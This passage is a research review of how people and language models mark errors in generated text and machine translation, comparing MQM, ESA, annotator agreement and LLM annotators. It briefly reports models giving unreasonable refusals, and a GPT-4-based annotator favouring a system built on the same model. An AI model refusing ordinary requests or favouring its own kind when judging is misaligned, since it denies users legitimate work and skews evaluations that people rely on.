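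The variation fell more slowly after about 30 paragraphs, so Dou and colleagues aimed for about 50 per model setting, which they consider enough for fairly robust results. That holds for the common error types, but a researcher studying the rare ones would need more text or would have to merge types.

Ranking translation systems is a different problem because it depends on whether the systems stay in the same order. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller evaluations from their MQM data and measured how well each ranking correlated with the full one. This gave them their figures of 951 ratings for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

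Chinese to English probably needed more because several of its systems were almost tied. Tencent's and OPPO's scores, for example, differed by 0.01 points out of 25. The raters also differed more in strictness.

Organisers should treat both numbers as minimums. The simulation took the full ranking as the truth, so it shows how many ratings would reproduce those translators' ranking. A different group might have ranked the closest systems differently, however many segments they rated.

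### Noise or different readers

There are signs in the data that annotators disagree both because of noise and because they have different standards. Averaging over more annotators will remove the noise, but it will also merge the different standards into the view of a typical reader, who may not exist.

The hotel study is the clearest case of noise, because a worker who puts the Hudson River in Dubai is making a factual error, not applying a different standard of accuracy. Most of the marks on Scarecrow's human-written articles were also mistakes, according to the researcher who checked them.

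Professional translators seem to have stable habits when they annotate errors. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, each translator annotated thousands of segments, with the same number from every system, so chance differences in the texts they received can't easily explain large differences between translators. For Chinese to English, the strictest translator gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. For fluency, one deducted 1.13 points and another only 0.33. For English to German, one translator hardly used the Awkward label.

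A more direct test is to have people annotate the same text twice. When Zouhar and colleagues did this with one translation on the screen, the same person's two scores differed by only about half as much as two people's scores. If inconsistency were the only cause of disagreement, the two differences should have been about equal. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from real differences in how annotators judge, though this experiment compared scores, and error marks might behave differently.

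Bryant and Ng had ten people correct the grammar of 50 student essays, then scored them using the others' corrections as the answer key. They found that people couldn't score above 75% on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. They argue that agreement is a weaker measure of quality when a sentence has more than one good correction. *BAIT* similarly calls its own token F1 of 0.50 the expected result of a difficult task, not a sign of weak annotation. That may be true, but careless annotators could also score 0.50, so the figure can't show whether the cause was the task or the annotation.

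How much annotators' disagreement matters depends on what the marks are for. Strict and lenient translators can still produce the same ranking of systems if each of them sees every system. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, translators marked errors and a separate group rated the same segments from 0 to 6. The two groups put the systems in mostly the same order, although their scores for individual segments had a rank correlation of only 0.5. An editor repairing a single paragraph can't rely on averages, so a mark by one annotator is worth checking even if nobody else made it.

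Researchers can also keep the disagreement as data. In a separate part of their study, Schmidtová and colleagues reused an earlier data set in which 30 people had judged each advertisement for invented or contradictory claims. They removed the people who failed an attention check and recorded the percentage of the rest who saw an invented claim, instead of taking a majority vote. Dou and colleagues suggest that the number of workers who mark a token could similarly measure how noticeable an error is. A low number is still ambiguous, because one mark out of ten may be a false alarm or may come from the only reader who noticed a real error.

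## What error profiles show that single scores hide

An error profile breaks down one system's or writer's errors by type. In an average sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, for example, Scarecrow's workers made 167 marks for Off-Prompt, 126 for Grammar and Usage and 115 for Redundant, but 14 for Encyclopedic and 9 for Bad Math. A profile pools hundreds or thousands of marks, so it can be useful even if many of them are doubtful, provided the annotators' mistakes aren't concentrated in one error type or one system.

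Marking errors is worth the extra work only if the error profile would lead to a different decision than a plain rating. Sometimes it does, but in the best-documented case the ratings would have been enough to rank the systems.

### Four models and the journalists

Dou and colleagues compared news paragraphs by journalists with paragraphs by four models. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), GPT-2 XL and Grover have 1.5 billion each, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. All four generated text with the same settings for choosing words.

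Workers made about 4.6 marks per pass over GPT-2 Small's text, 3.8 each for GPT-2 XL and Grover, 3.0 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for the journalists. By this count, models improved steadily and GPT-3 had almost caught up with people. But the separate error types, measured by span coverage, followed four different patterns.

| Pattern | Types |
|---|---|
| Fell with news training and with larger models | Encyclopedic, Commonsense, Incoherent |
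| Levelled off at GPT-3 | Off-Prompt, Bad Math, Grammar and Usage |
| Rose in medium or large models, lower in human text | Self-Contradiction, Redundant |
| Highest in human text | Needs Google, Technical Jargon |

The journalists' total was so close to GPT-3's partly because annotators marked the most reader issues, which aren't errors, in the journalists' text. GPT-3 had improved greatly at making sense but much less at staying on the subject. A developer who saw only the totals would not have known which of these to work on.

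The totals would also have hidden the change from GPT-2 Small's repeated words to GPT-3's repeated topics. A program can catch a repeated word easily but would struggle to catch one idea worded three ways. Dou and colleagues suspect that the repeated topics were a symptom of a larger problem with structure. A model can stay on an idea too long and seem stuck, or move on too quickly without linking its ideas and become incoherent.

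These results are dated, because far stronger models have replaced GPT-3. The conclusion about mathematics has held up worst. Dou and colleagues wrote in their abstract that common sense had been improving with larger models while math had not, but language models now prove research-level theorems. The evidence was weak even then, because Bad Math marks were so rare. Of the three error types that levelled off, they describe only Bad Math as saturated for news text, since people still did better than the models on the other two. News paragraphs contain little arithmetic, so they were a poor test of it.

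The comparison also can't prove that size caused the improvements. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 XL, but it was also trained on different data. Only the comparison between GPT-2 XL and Grover holds size constant, and in that comparison the training data made a difference.

### Trading one fault for another

Dou and colleagues also varied how GPT-3 chose its words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a program converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Three settings affect the choice:

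- Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At zero, it always takes the likeliest one.
- Top-p limits the choice to the likeliest tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p. A p of 0.4 leaves far fewer candidates than a p of 0.96.
- The frequency penalty lowers the score of tokens the model has already used. If a token has appeared c times, its new score is its old score minus c × α. Dou and colleagues set α to either 0 or 1.

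They tested seven combinations of temperature and top-p, each with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, more randomness led to more Off-Prompt errors and fewer Redundant ones, because a model that chooses from a larger pool of words is more likely to stray from the prompt and less likely to repeat itself.

An overall quality score would hide this trade-off, because a setting that makes the text wander could get the same score as one that makes it repetitive. A developer would want to know which problem the text has, since reducing randomness is the remedy for wandering and increasing it is the remedy for repetition.

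The penalty reduced total error coverage at every setting and reversed the effect of randomness. The least random setting was the worst without the penalty, with more errors than GPT-2 XL, but the best with it. One of the researchers later audited text produced at that setting with the penalty, alongside the journalists' articles. The error profile suggests that low randomness kept GPT-3 on the subject but made it repeat itself, and that the penalty removed much of the repetition.

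The direction of an effect can depend on which total a researcher uses. At the most random setting, the penalty on repeated words lowered error coverage but raised the number of marks of all kinds from about 3.0 to 3.5 per pass. The extra marks may have been short, or many of them may have been reader issues, which the coverage figure leaves out. Reader issues might increase because the penalty could well push a model towards new names and technical terms.

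### A human translation in tenth place

*Experts, Errors, and Context* reports two rankings for Human-P, a deliberately free German paraphrase. In the original WMT 2020 ratings, it came last of ten translations, behind all seven machine systems. When professional translators marked errors using MQM, it came third, behind only the other two human translations.

It is tempting to credit the error marks for this, but the simple ratings by crowd workers and professionals allow a more careful comparison.

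| English to German | WMT ratings | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

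Human-P rose from fifth with the crowd to third with the first group of professionals. Both groups used the same scale, so the rise came from better raters, or perhaps from having three ratings per segment instead of one. The two groups of professionals had similar training but did different tasks, and both ranked Human-P third, so having raters mark errors made no difference to its rank.

More complete data probably explains much of the earlier jump from tenth to fifth, though the two evaluations also used different scales. The crowd rated every segment of every translation, while the WMT raters supplied fewer than one rating for every two segments and rated different documents for different systems. Expertise can't explain the jump, because the WMT raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, who presumably knew more about translation than the crowd did.

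The Chinese-to-English results are even clearer evidence that rater expertise matters. Crowd workers ranked a machine system, THUNLP, first, but the professionals' simple ratings produced the same ranking as MQM, except for a tie between two systems whose MQM scores were close.

Freitag and colleagues accept that simple ratings by professionals seem to be enough for an evaluation like WMT, but they argue that MQM is still needed when systems are close. Their example is a pair of Chinese to English systems, DiDi and Tencent, which differ by only 0.04 points in the simple ratings and by 0.19 under MQM. (The scores in their results table differ by 0.29.) These raw differences aren't comparable, because the simple scale runs from 0 to 6 and MQM from 0 to 25. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is about 29% in the simple ratings and 35% under MQM, so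 MQM's advantage is small at best.

The gap between human and machine translation looks larger under MQM for English to German, where the distance from Human-P to the best machine system grows from 20% of the full range of scores to 27%. For Chinese to English, the distance is 58% under both methods.

A researcher who only wants a ranking could also use much less detailed annotations. If only Major errors are counted, one pair of neighbouring systems swaps places in each language pair, and the rest of the ranking stays the same. For Chinese to English, the weights make this almost inevitable, because Major errors account for around 80% or more of every system's points. The result is more informative for English to German, where they account for only about half of the machine systems' points. Systems with more Major errors mostly had more Minor ones as well.

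Minor errors alone would be a poor basis for ranking the Chinese-to-English translations. All ten had minor-error scores between 0.74 and 0.82 points, and the highest score went to a human translation that ranked second overall.

### Close totals with different causes

This study therefore supports using MQM more for diagnosing errors than for ranking systems. The three best machine systems for English to German had fairly similar totals. The table gives penalty points per segment, where lower is better.

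| Errors | Human average | Tohoku-AIP-NTT | OPPO | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.026 | 1.219 | 1.244 |
| Omission | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.120 |
| Addition | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Non-translation | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| All fluency errors | 0.150 | 0.303 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Punctuation alone | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| All errors | 0.829 | 2.017 | 2.247 | 2.332 |

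Freitag and colleagues describe Tohoku-AIP-NTT as outstanding in accuracy but average in fluency, and eTranslation as excellent in fluency but worse in accuracy. OPPO falls between them. A publisher of technical manuals might choose Tohoku-AIP-NTT, while a travel magazine might choose eTranslation.

The difference in accuracy holds up, but Tohoku-AIP-NTT's apparent weakness in fluency is mostly punctuation. Without punctuation errors, its fluency score falls to 0.236, slightly better than eTranslation's 0.242. Broad error groups can therefore hide as much as an overall score does. The detailed error types are worth keeping because this problem could not have been found without them.

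The detailed error types also help explain why OPPO beat eTranslation. Their totals differ by 0.085 points. eTranslation's extra omissions and garbled segments add up to 0.086 points, and its other differences from OPPO roughly cancel out. Its developers could therefore benefit from working on omissions and garbled segments first.

The human translations had fewer errors than the machine translations in almost every category, but they had more additions. They received nearly three times as many penalty points for additions in German and over four times as many in English. The English ones also lost more points for omissions and spelling. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a text read well. An overall score would hide this habit because the human translations had a much lower rate of mistranslation.

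Averages also hide differences between documents. The human translations into German had about one penalty point per segment in almost every document. The machine translations came close to that in some documents and were far worse in others, and all the systems did badly on mostly the same documents. A client with a difficult document would therefore learn little from a system's average.

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how an error profile can change a practical choice. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, they had nine language models translate literary texts and then revise their own translations. The table gives the changes in DeepSeek-V3's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, under six kinds of instruction.

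| Instruction | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the translation | +3.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Criticise it, then revise | +3.5 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Correct accuracy errors | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Correct fluency errors | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Work through several steps | +1.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Rewrite without the source | −0.8 | −3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |

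Anyone choosing an instruction by overall score would simply ask the model to improve its translation, and would get smoother prose with slightly less accurate content. Someone translating a contract should prefer the third instruction, even though it raises the overall score less.

A language model assigned these scores, and they aren't entirely consistent. Working through several steps improved the overall score even though all three components got worse, which is odd even if the overall score covers some other errors. But Tan and colleagues found the same general pattern when people marked errors and rated the translations. In separate pairwise comparisons, people preferred the revised version for fluency 98% of the time, while their preferences on meaning were much more mixed.

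### Three copy-editors and the word "slop"

In the studies described so far, annotators who rated texts on a simple scale and those who marked errors mostly agreed on which texts were better. Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors do both tasks on the same texts, and the editors barely agreed on the overall verdicts. Each editor read a text, decided whether it was "slop", and then marked spans using the seven codes from the earlier survey of experts. Each annotated 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries, and all three annotated the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

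| Pair of editors | Verdict, Cohen's kappa | Verdict, Gwet's AC1 | Overlap of marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Cohen's kappa is near zero for all three pairs of editors, so they agreed on the verdict about as often as chance would predict. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but works better when one answer is much more common than the other, is low as well. Agreement was higher for news alone, with AC1 between 0.12 and 0.42. The overlap figures are for the news articles. Editors 1 and 2 agreed the least on the verdict, even though they overlapped the most in what they marked.

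This is weaker evidence for marks over verdicts than it seems, because the columns aren't equally strict. The overlap measure doesn't correct for chance, and it counts a piece of text that neither editor marked as perfect agreement. Editor 3 also made more than three times as many marks per article as editor 2, which makes it easier for editor 2's marks to overlap with something. Kappa for which codes applied to a text was again low, from 0.01 for Tone to 0.18 for Factuality. The editors often objected to the same passages, but they agreed much less on what was wrong with them or whether the whole text was bad.

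Texts with more marks were more likely to be labelled "slop", with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers. Shaib and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to all the texts together and found that every code raised the odds of a "slop" label, with Relevance raising them the most.

The important codes were Relevance, Density, Tone, Coherence and Bias for news articles, but Factuality and Structure for short answers. A verdict of "slop" therefore meant roughly that an article was padded and badly written, or that an answer was wrong or badly organised. A developer who knew only the percentage of "slop" in each set could easily try to fix the wrong problem.

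The regression has some weaknesses as evidence. The editors gave their verdicts before they marked anything, so an editor who had just called a text slop may have looked harder for faults to support the decision. The short answers had only 192 marks, compared with 1,520 for news. The three editors also had different standards. Density was the only significant code for editor 2, while editor 1 also gave weight to Relevance, Factuality and Bias, and no code was significant for editor 3. Three other editors might have produced a different set of important codes.

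### Errors that overall ratings underweight

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, avoided the first of these weaknesses by using separate groups of people. Crowd workers in one group answered yes or no to whether a response contained each of ten kinds of error, without marking spans. The other group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, written by four language models or taken from human-written references.

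Hosking and colleagues used a Lasso regression to see which errors the ratings reflected. This method predicts the rating from the errors and drops any error type that adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten types had some effect, with unreasonable refusals lowering the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less, although most users presumably care about both. The four types with no effect, which included harmful content and poor grammar, each occurred in under 1% of responses, so the study provides little evidence of how much they matter.

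Two of the models show what a rating can miss.

| | Falcon 40B | MPT 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by people who only rated | 3.79 | 3.76 |
| Rating by people who also checked for errors | 3.66 | 3.77 |
| Inconsistent with the request | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Irrelevant content | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Wrong format or length | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Factual errors | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The models look equal in the first row, but Falcon misrepresented the request more than twice as often as MPT. The counts are small. If each system supplied a fifth of the responses, 8.1% is about 14 responses and 3.1% is about 5. Still, Falcon did worse on most error types, and MPT did noticeably worse only on factual errors.

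The order changes in the second row, where the workers who had to check for errors put MPT ahead. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, because the checklist influences what people care about. ESA deliberately does something similar by asking annotators to mark errors before they give a score. Unlike the comparison of professional translators, this result suggests that looking for errors can change a ranking. The effect may matter more for crowd workers, who are less likely than professionals to check for errors without being asked.

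But people can miss errors even when asked to look for them. Hosking and colleagues generated another 1,500 responses, telling the models to write in different styles, such as cautiously or very confidently. Crowd workers checked the responses and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers |
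|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest factual errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. The 300 responses were spread over five styles, so each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 responses at most, and the differences between styles in the last column are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But they found about eleven times as many errors in the confident responses as the crowd did, which is hard to explain by a small sample or by strictness.

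This also casts some doubt on the regression. If crowd workers missed most of the factual errors, their labels would be a poor guide to which responses were false, and factual errors would seem to have little effect on the ratings even if the raters cared about them. The workers' general impression of a response also affected their labels. As a check, Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with responses written for a different prompt. The workers rightly called these irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

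A crowd's error profile can therefore be wrong in the same direction as its ratings. The workers in this study tended to rate confident responses higher and to find fewer errors in them. Both measures would have misled a developer who wanted to know how often a model states falsehoods. The developer would have needed to pay for annotators who check the facts.

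## Language models as annotators and as assistants to annotators

Kasner and colleagues paid crowd workers about 50 cents to mark the errors in one short text. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same job for about a third of a cent. At that price, a model somewhat worse than a person could still be useful if most of the errors it marked were real. This is hard to establish because people disagree so much about which errors are real.

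### How a model marks a span

Kasner and colleagues gave the models the same guidelines as the human annotators. For texts generated from data, the guidelines list the error types with an example of each and give hints, such as to accept 11°C where the data have 10.71°C. The prompt asks for JSON with three items for each marked error: a short reason, the exact words at issue and the number of the error type. The software blocks any output that would break this format. The reason comes first, so the model has to justify a mark before it quotes the words. A separate program finds the quoted words in the text and highlights them.

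The program has to search for the quoted words because models are bad at giving positions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout and colleagues had four models give both the position and the words of each error. For every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to different words from the ones it had quoted. The researchers ignored the positions and used the first place where the quoted words appeared. This can mark the wrong place if the words appear twice. For example, if a model quotes a repeated phrase to mark a Redundant error, the program will highlight the first occurrence instead of the repetition.

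Some errors, such as translating a name in two ways, have no single position in the text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an error detector built on GPT-4.1-mini that leaves such errors out of its list of spans.

In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) compared three ways for a model to mark errors, testing them on four tasks. The model can copy out the whole text with tags around the errors, give their numerical positions, or quote the words. Tagging was the most reliable, while quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens. They also developed a version of quoting in which the model can only produce words that appear in the text, so a program can always find them.

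The content of the prompt also affects how well a model annotates. In a pilot by Kasner and colleagues, removing the detailed guidelines lowered the F1 of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking it to reason step by step lowered F1 to 0.09, because the model generated arguments against marking real errors. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that small Qwen3 models caught more translation errors when the prompt described more MQM error types, but also raised more false alarms.

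### Six models on three tasks

Kasner and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 (a 70-billion-parameter version), o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all of which newer models have since replaced. The first task was to find errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports generated from data. The second was to mark errors in WMT 2024 translations, and the third was to mark 18 categories of propaganda technique in news articles.

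The table compares the models with human annotators. F1 gives partial credit for partial overlap, and gamma also allows for near misses and chance.

| Task | Human annotators | F1, same category | F1, any category | Best gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from data | Screened crowd workers | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.27 (o3-mini) |
| Translation | Professional translators | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.13 (Claude 3.7) |
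| Propaganda | Experts | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.20 (Gemini 2.0) |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. On text generated from data, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 mostly agreed with the human annotations at least as well as two crowd workers agreed with each other. Kasner and colleagues plot the crowd workers' agreement but don't give the figure. On propaganda, the experts' gamma with each other was 0.31, well above the best model's, which is 0.16 in the paper's main text but 0.20 in its detailed results. For translation, they give no human figure because few of the texts had two annotators and agreement varied widely between languages.

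The translation data show that most models marked too much. The translators marked 0.7 errors per text and left 66% of texts unmarked. Llama 3.3 marked 2.3 errors per text and left 6% unmarked, although Gemini 2.0 was close to the translators at 0.8. The models' averages also varied much less between languages. The translators marked 0.2 errors per text in Japanese and 2.5 in Icelandic, while the models averaged 1.3 and 1.9. Different translators worked on each language, so some of the human variation may come from differences in strictness. But a model that marks a similar number of errors in good and bad translations is of limited use for telling them apart.

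The researchers then checked a sample of marks without knowing which model had made them. On text generated from data, they judged 52 of 108 model marks correct, and 49 of 108 marks by crowd workers. One model wrongly reported that wind speed data were missing, and another marked a passage as an error but explained that it agreed with the data. Only one person checked each mark. The sample also took equal numbers from each category, so these proportions don't represent the marks as a whole. Still, the crowd workers were evidently no more accurate than the models.

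The check also suggests that F1 understates how good the models are. Even when category is ignored, only 51% of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with human marks. The rest counted against the models, although it contained real errors that the human annotators had missed.

### Minor errors and the wrong Arabic

Almaghout and colleagues compared models across many more languages and reported human agreement throughout. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning turned off or down for the last three. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, at least, already have successors. The table gives average F1 on the ESA data from WMT 2025.

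| What had to match | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Spans share at least one character | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Characters inside the spans | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Spans overlap and both are major | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| Spans overlap and both are minor | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Both mark missing content | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Segment has no errors | 0.47 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

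The first two rows are nearly equal for people but far apart for models. The models often marked near the right place but covered too much or too little text. The researchers' workaround may explain part of this gap, since using the first match would put some marks in the wrong place.

The models did better on the MQM data from WMT 2023, with an F1 of 0.39 to 0.44 for overlapping spans, compared with 0.51 between human annotators. On mistranslations, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the annotators as well as they agreed with each other. These texts have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The models were still weak on minor errors, with an F1 of 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between annotators. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly decide which of two good systems ranks higher, so this weakness will matter more as translation improves.

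The models did worst on translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic but were in Modern Standard Arabic. They were instructed to score these zero, as people had, but gave them high scores, apparently because the translations were otherwise accurate. Anyone who relied on those scores would have favoured systems that wrote the wrong variety of Arabic.

Models came closer to people on overall scores than on spans. In 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other, and in 20 it agreed significantly worse. A model can also help find bad human annotations. For Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of annotation than with the other, which is partly why the researchers suspect that one round was faulty.

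### GPT-5 and the copy-editors

Style is even harder for models to annotate. Shaib and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, mark spans using the same guide to "slop" as their copy-editors. The paper's text and table give different results. The text reports precision of 0.08 and recall of 0.12 without examples, rising to 0.13 and 0.19 with five examples. The table reports 0.14 and 0.11 without examples, and 0.13 and 0.10 with five. Examples helped only according to the figures in the text, but in both sets of figures GPT-5 missed at least four fifths of what the editors had marked.

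The researchers also had GPT-5 look for one code at a time in the news articles. It marked something in 80% of articles, and the editors did in 82%. Its precision in picking out the articles the editors had marked was 0.81, and its recall was 0.83. A program that picked 80% of the articles at random would score about the same, because the editors marked something in most of them. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that GPT-5 largely agreed with the editors about which articles contained such passages. The spans it marked hardly matched the editors' spans, with an average precision of 0.16 and recall of 0.03.

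GPT-5 called only 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop. Its agreement with the editors on this verdict was near zero, but so was the editors' agreement with each other, so no model could have matched them all. The poor match on spans may be partly due to a lack of training rather than ability. A much smaller model, Qwen-7B, reached a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 after training on the editors' marks.

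### What counts as a match

Popov and colleagues tested the newest error annotators discussed here, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer models have replaced these too. They compared the models with the linguists from their severity test, on the same English-to-Russian translations. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses the later Gemini 3.5 Flash, but to mark passages in which a model disputes a user's false statement rather than to annotate errors.

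The prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 31.3 on a scale of 0 to 100 with an older prompt called GEMBA-MQM, and 48.7 with a short set of instructions and two worked examples. The choice of examples also mattered. In tests with GPT-5.2, examples from ordinary WMT annotations lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, while two examples that several linguists had agreed on, chosen to cover most error types and severities, raised it to 44.8.

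A score of 48.7 is slightly above the 45.5 that one expert scored against another. But when Popov and colleagues scored the same marks in three ways, the ranking of people and models changed with the method. The first method gives full credit if two spans share at least one character. The second gives credit in proportion to the overlap, and the third uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two marks describe the same error.

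| F1 against the experts | One shared character | Credit by overlap | GPT-5.4 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 45.5 | About 40 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | About 35 | 51.7 to 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 39.6 | 51.7 |

The approximate figures follow from the changes in precision and recall that Popov and colleagues report. All three models score higher than the expert under the first method but lower under the second, where Gemini nearly matches the expert. The models lose 14 to 20 points of precision because their marks often extend beyond the experts'. If an expert marks two words and a model marks the whole clause, the first method treats them as a perfect match.

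Popov and colleagues prefer the first method because they mainly want to know whether a model finds the error. That is reasonable for a developer who will read the marked sentence anyway, but it favours long marks, which are more likely to overlap with an expert's. The third method should avoid both problems, but it has GPT-5.4 judge its own work along with its competitors'.

The best result came from combining the three models' reports and using Claude Opus 4.6 to select which marks to keep. This combination scored 52.1 under the first method and 56.4 under the third. Annotating 10,000 segments this way would cost about $1,720, compared with $48,920 for one pass by a professional linguist and $85 for GPT-5.4 alone.

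Models that matched an expert at finding errors weren't always as good at choosing between translations. Popov and colleagues used each annotator's error marks to predict which of two translations an expert would score higher. The predictions were right 75.3% of the time with another expert's marks, 74.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 69.3% with the combined models' and 67.0% with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the three single models but was worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at ranking translations.

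The method worked fairly well in other languages. With the same prompt and Russian examples, GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than a second human annotator on four of five other language pairs when scored by the lenient first method. Its F1 was lower than the annotator's on English to Italian, where only 12% of its marks matched a human mark. The second annotator reached only 20%, so GPT-5.4's low figure is partly due to how few errors the human annotators marked.

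### Starting from suggested marks

A model can also suggest marks for a person to correct. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) added this step to ESA. A program based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, used a version of the GEMBA prompt to mark errors in German translations. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks before scoring each segment themselves.

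| | Plain ESA | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same, with scores calculated from the marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The time per error, the figure highlighted in the abstract, fell by more than half. But the program had already marked 1.51 errors per segment, so the translators were mostly deciding whether to keep a mark, which is quicker than finding an error. The time per segment, which is what an organiser pays for, fell by only a tenth. Skipping segments in which the program finds no errors could save more. These were nearly a quarter of the total, and translators marked no errors in 88% of them. Skipping them would have changed the order of only one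 pair of systems.

The higher agreement is partly an artefact, because if two people start from the same marks and change nothing, the scores calculated from those marks will agree perfectly. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the scores that people entered themselves to be better evidence, because the program didn't suggest a score. However, it did show both annotators the same supposed errors, so a false mark could lead both to lower their scores, which would raise agreement while making the scores less accurate.

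A comparison with annotators who never saw the suggestions is more convincing. The assisted scores correlated at 0.29 with the original MQM scores from WMT 2023, and the unassisted ESA scores at 0.24. The improvement is modest, but it can't be explained by annotators seeing the same suggestions.

The translators looked for errors beyond those suggested to them. Zouhar and colleagues kept the random words in the attention checks out of the suggestions, and the assisted group still marked them 71% of the time, against 56% for plain ESA. But the assisted group gave the damaged version a lower score in only 76% of cases, against 86% for plain ESA. Both the program and the people it assisted also ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a bias towards systems built on the same model and suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

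### Revising earlier marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) designed a better test of whether a second pass improves the marks. Professional translators revised marks on news translations without knowing who had made the marks, which were their own, a colleague's or from one of two automatic systems. The systems were based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now long out of date.

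| Chinese to English, as a share of the earlier marks | Own | Colleague's | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81% | 62% | 48% |
| Changed | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| Deleted | 11% | 25% | 29% |
| New marks added | 30% | 59% | 174% |

The translators added so many marks to the automatic ones because they normally marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, a similar GPT-4 program had marked more than three times as many errors as the translators. The texts overlapped only partly, but this suggests that a program can seem to mark too few errors compared with one group of people and too many compared with another. Whether annotators spend their time deleting marks or adding them therefore depends on their own habits as well as on the model.

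To test whether the translators trusted the earlier marks too much, Riley and colleagues added false major errors to words that nobody had marked. On average, the translators left 13% of these unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. Most translators kept a smaller share than that, but one kept 79%. A few careless reviewers could therefore leave many of a model's false errors in place.

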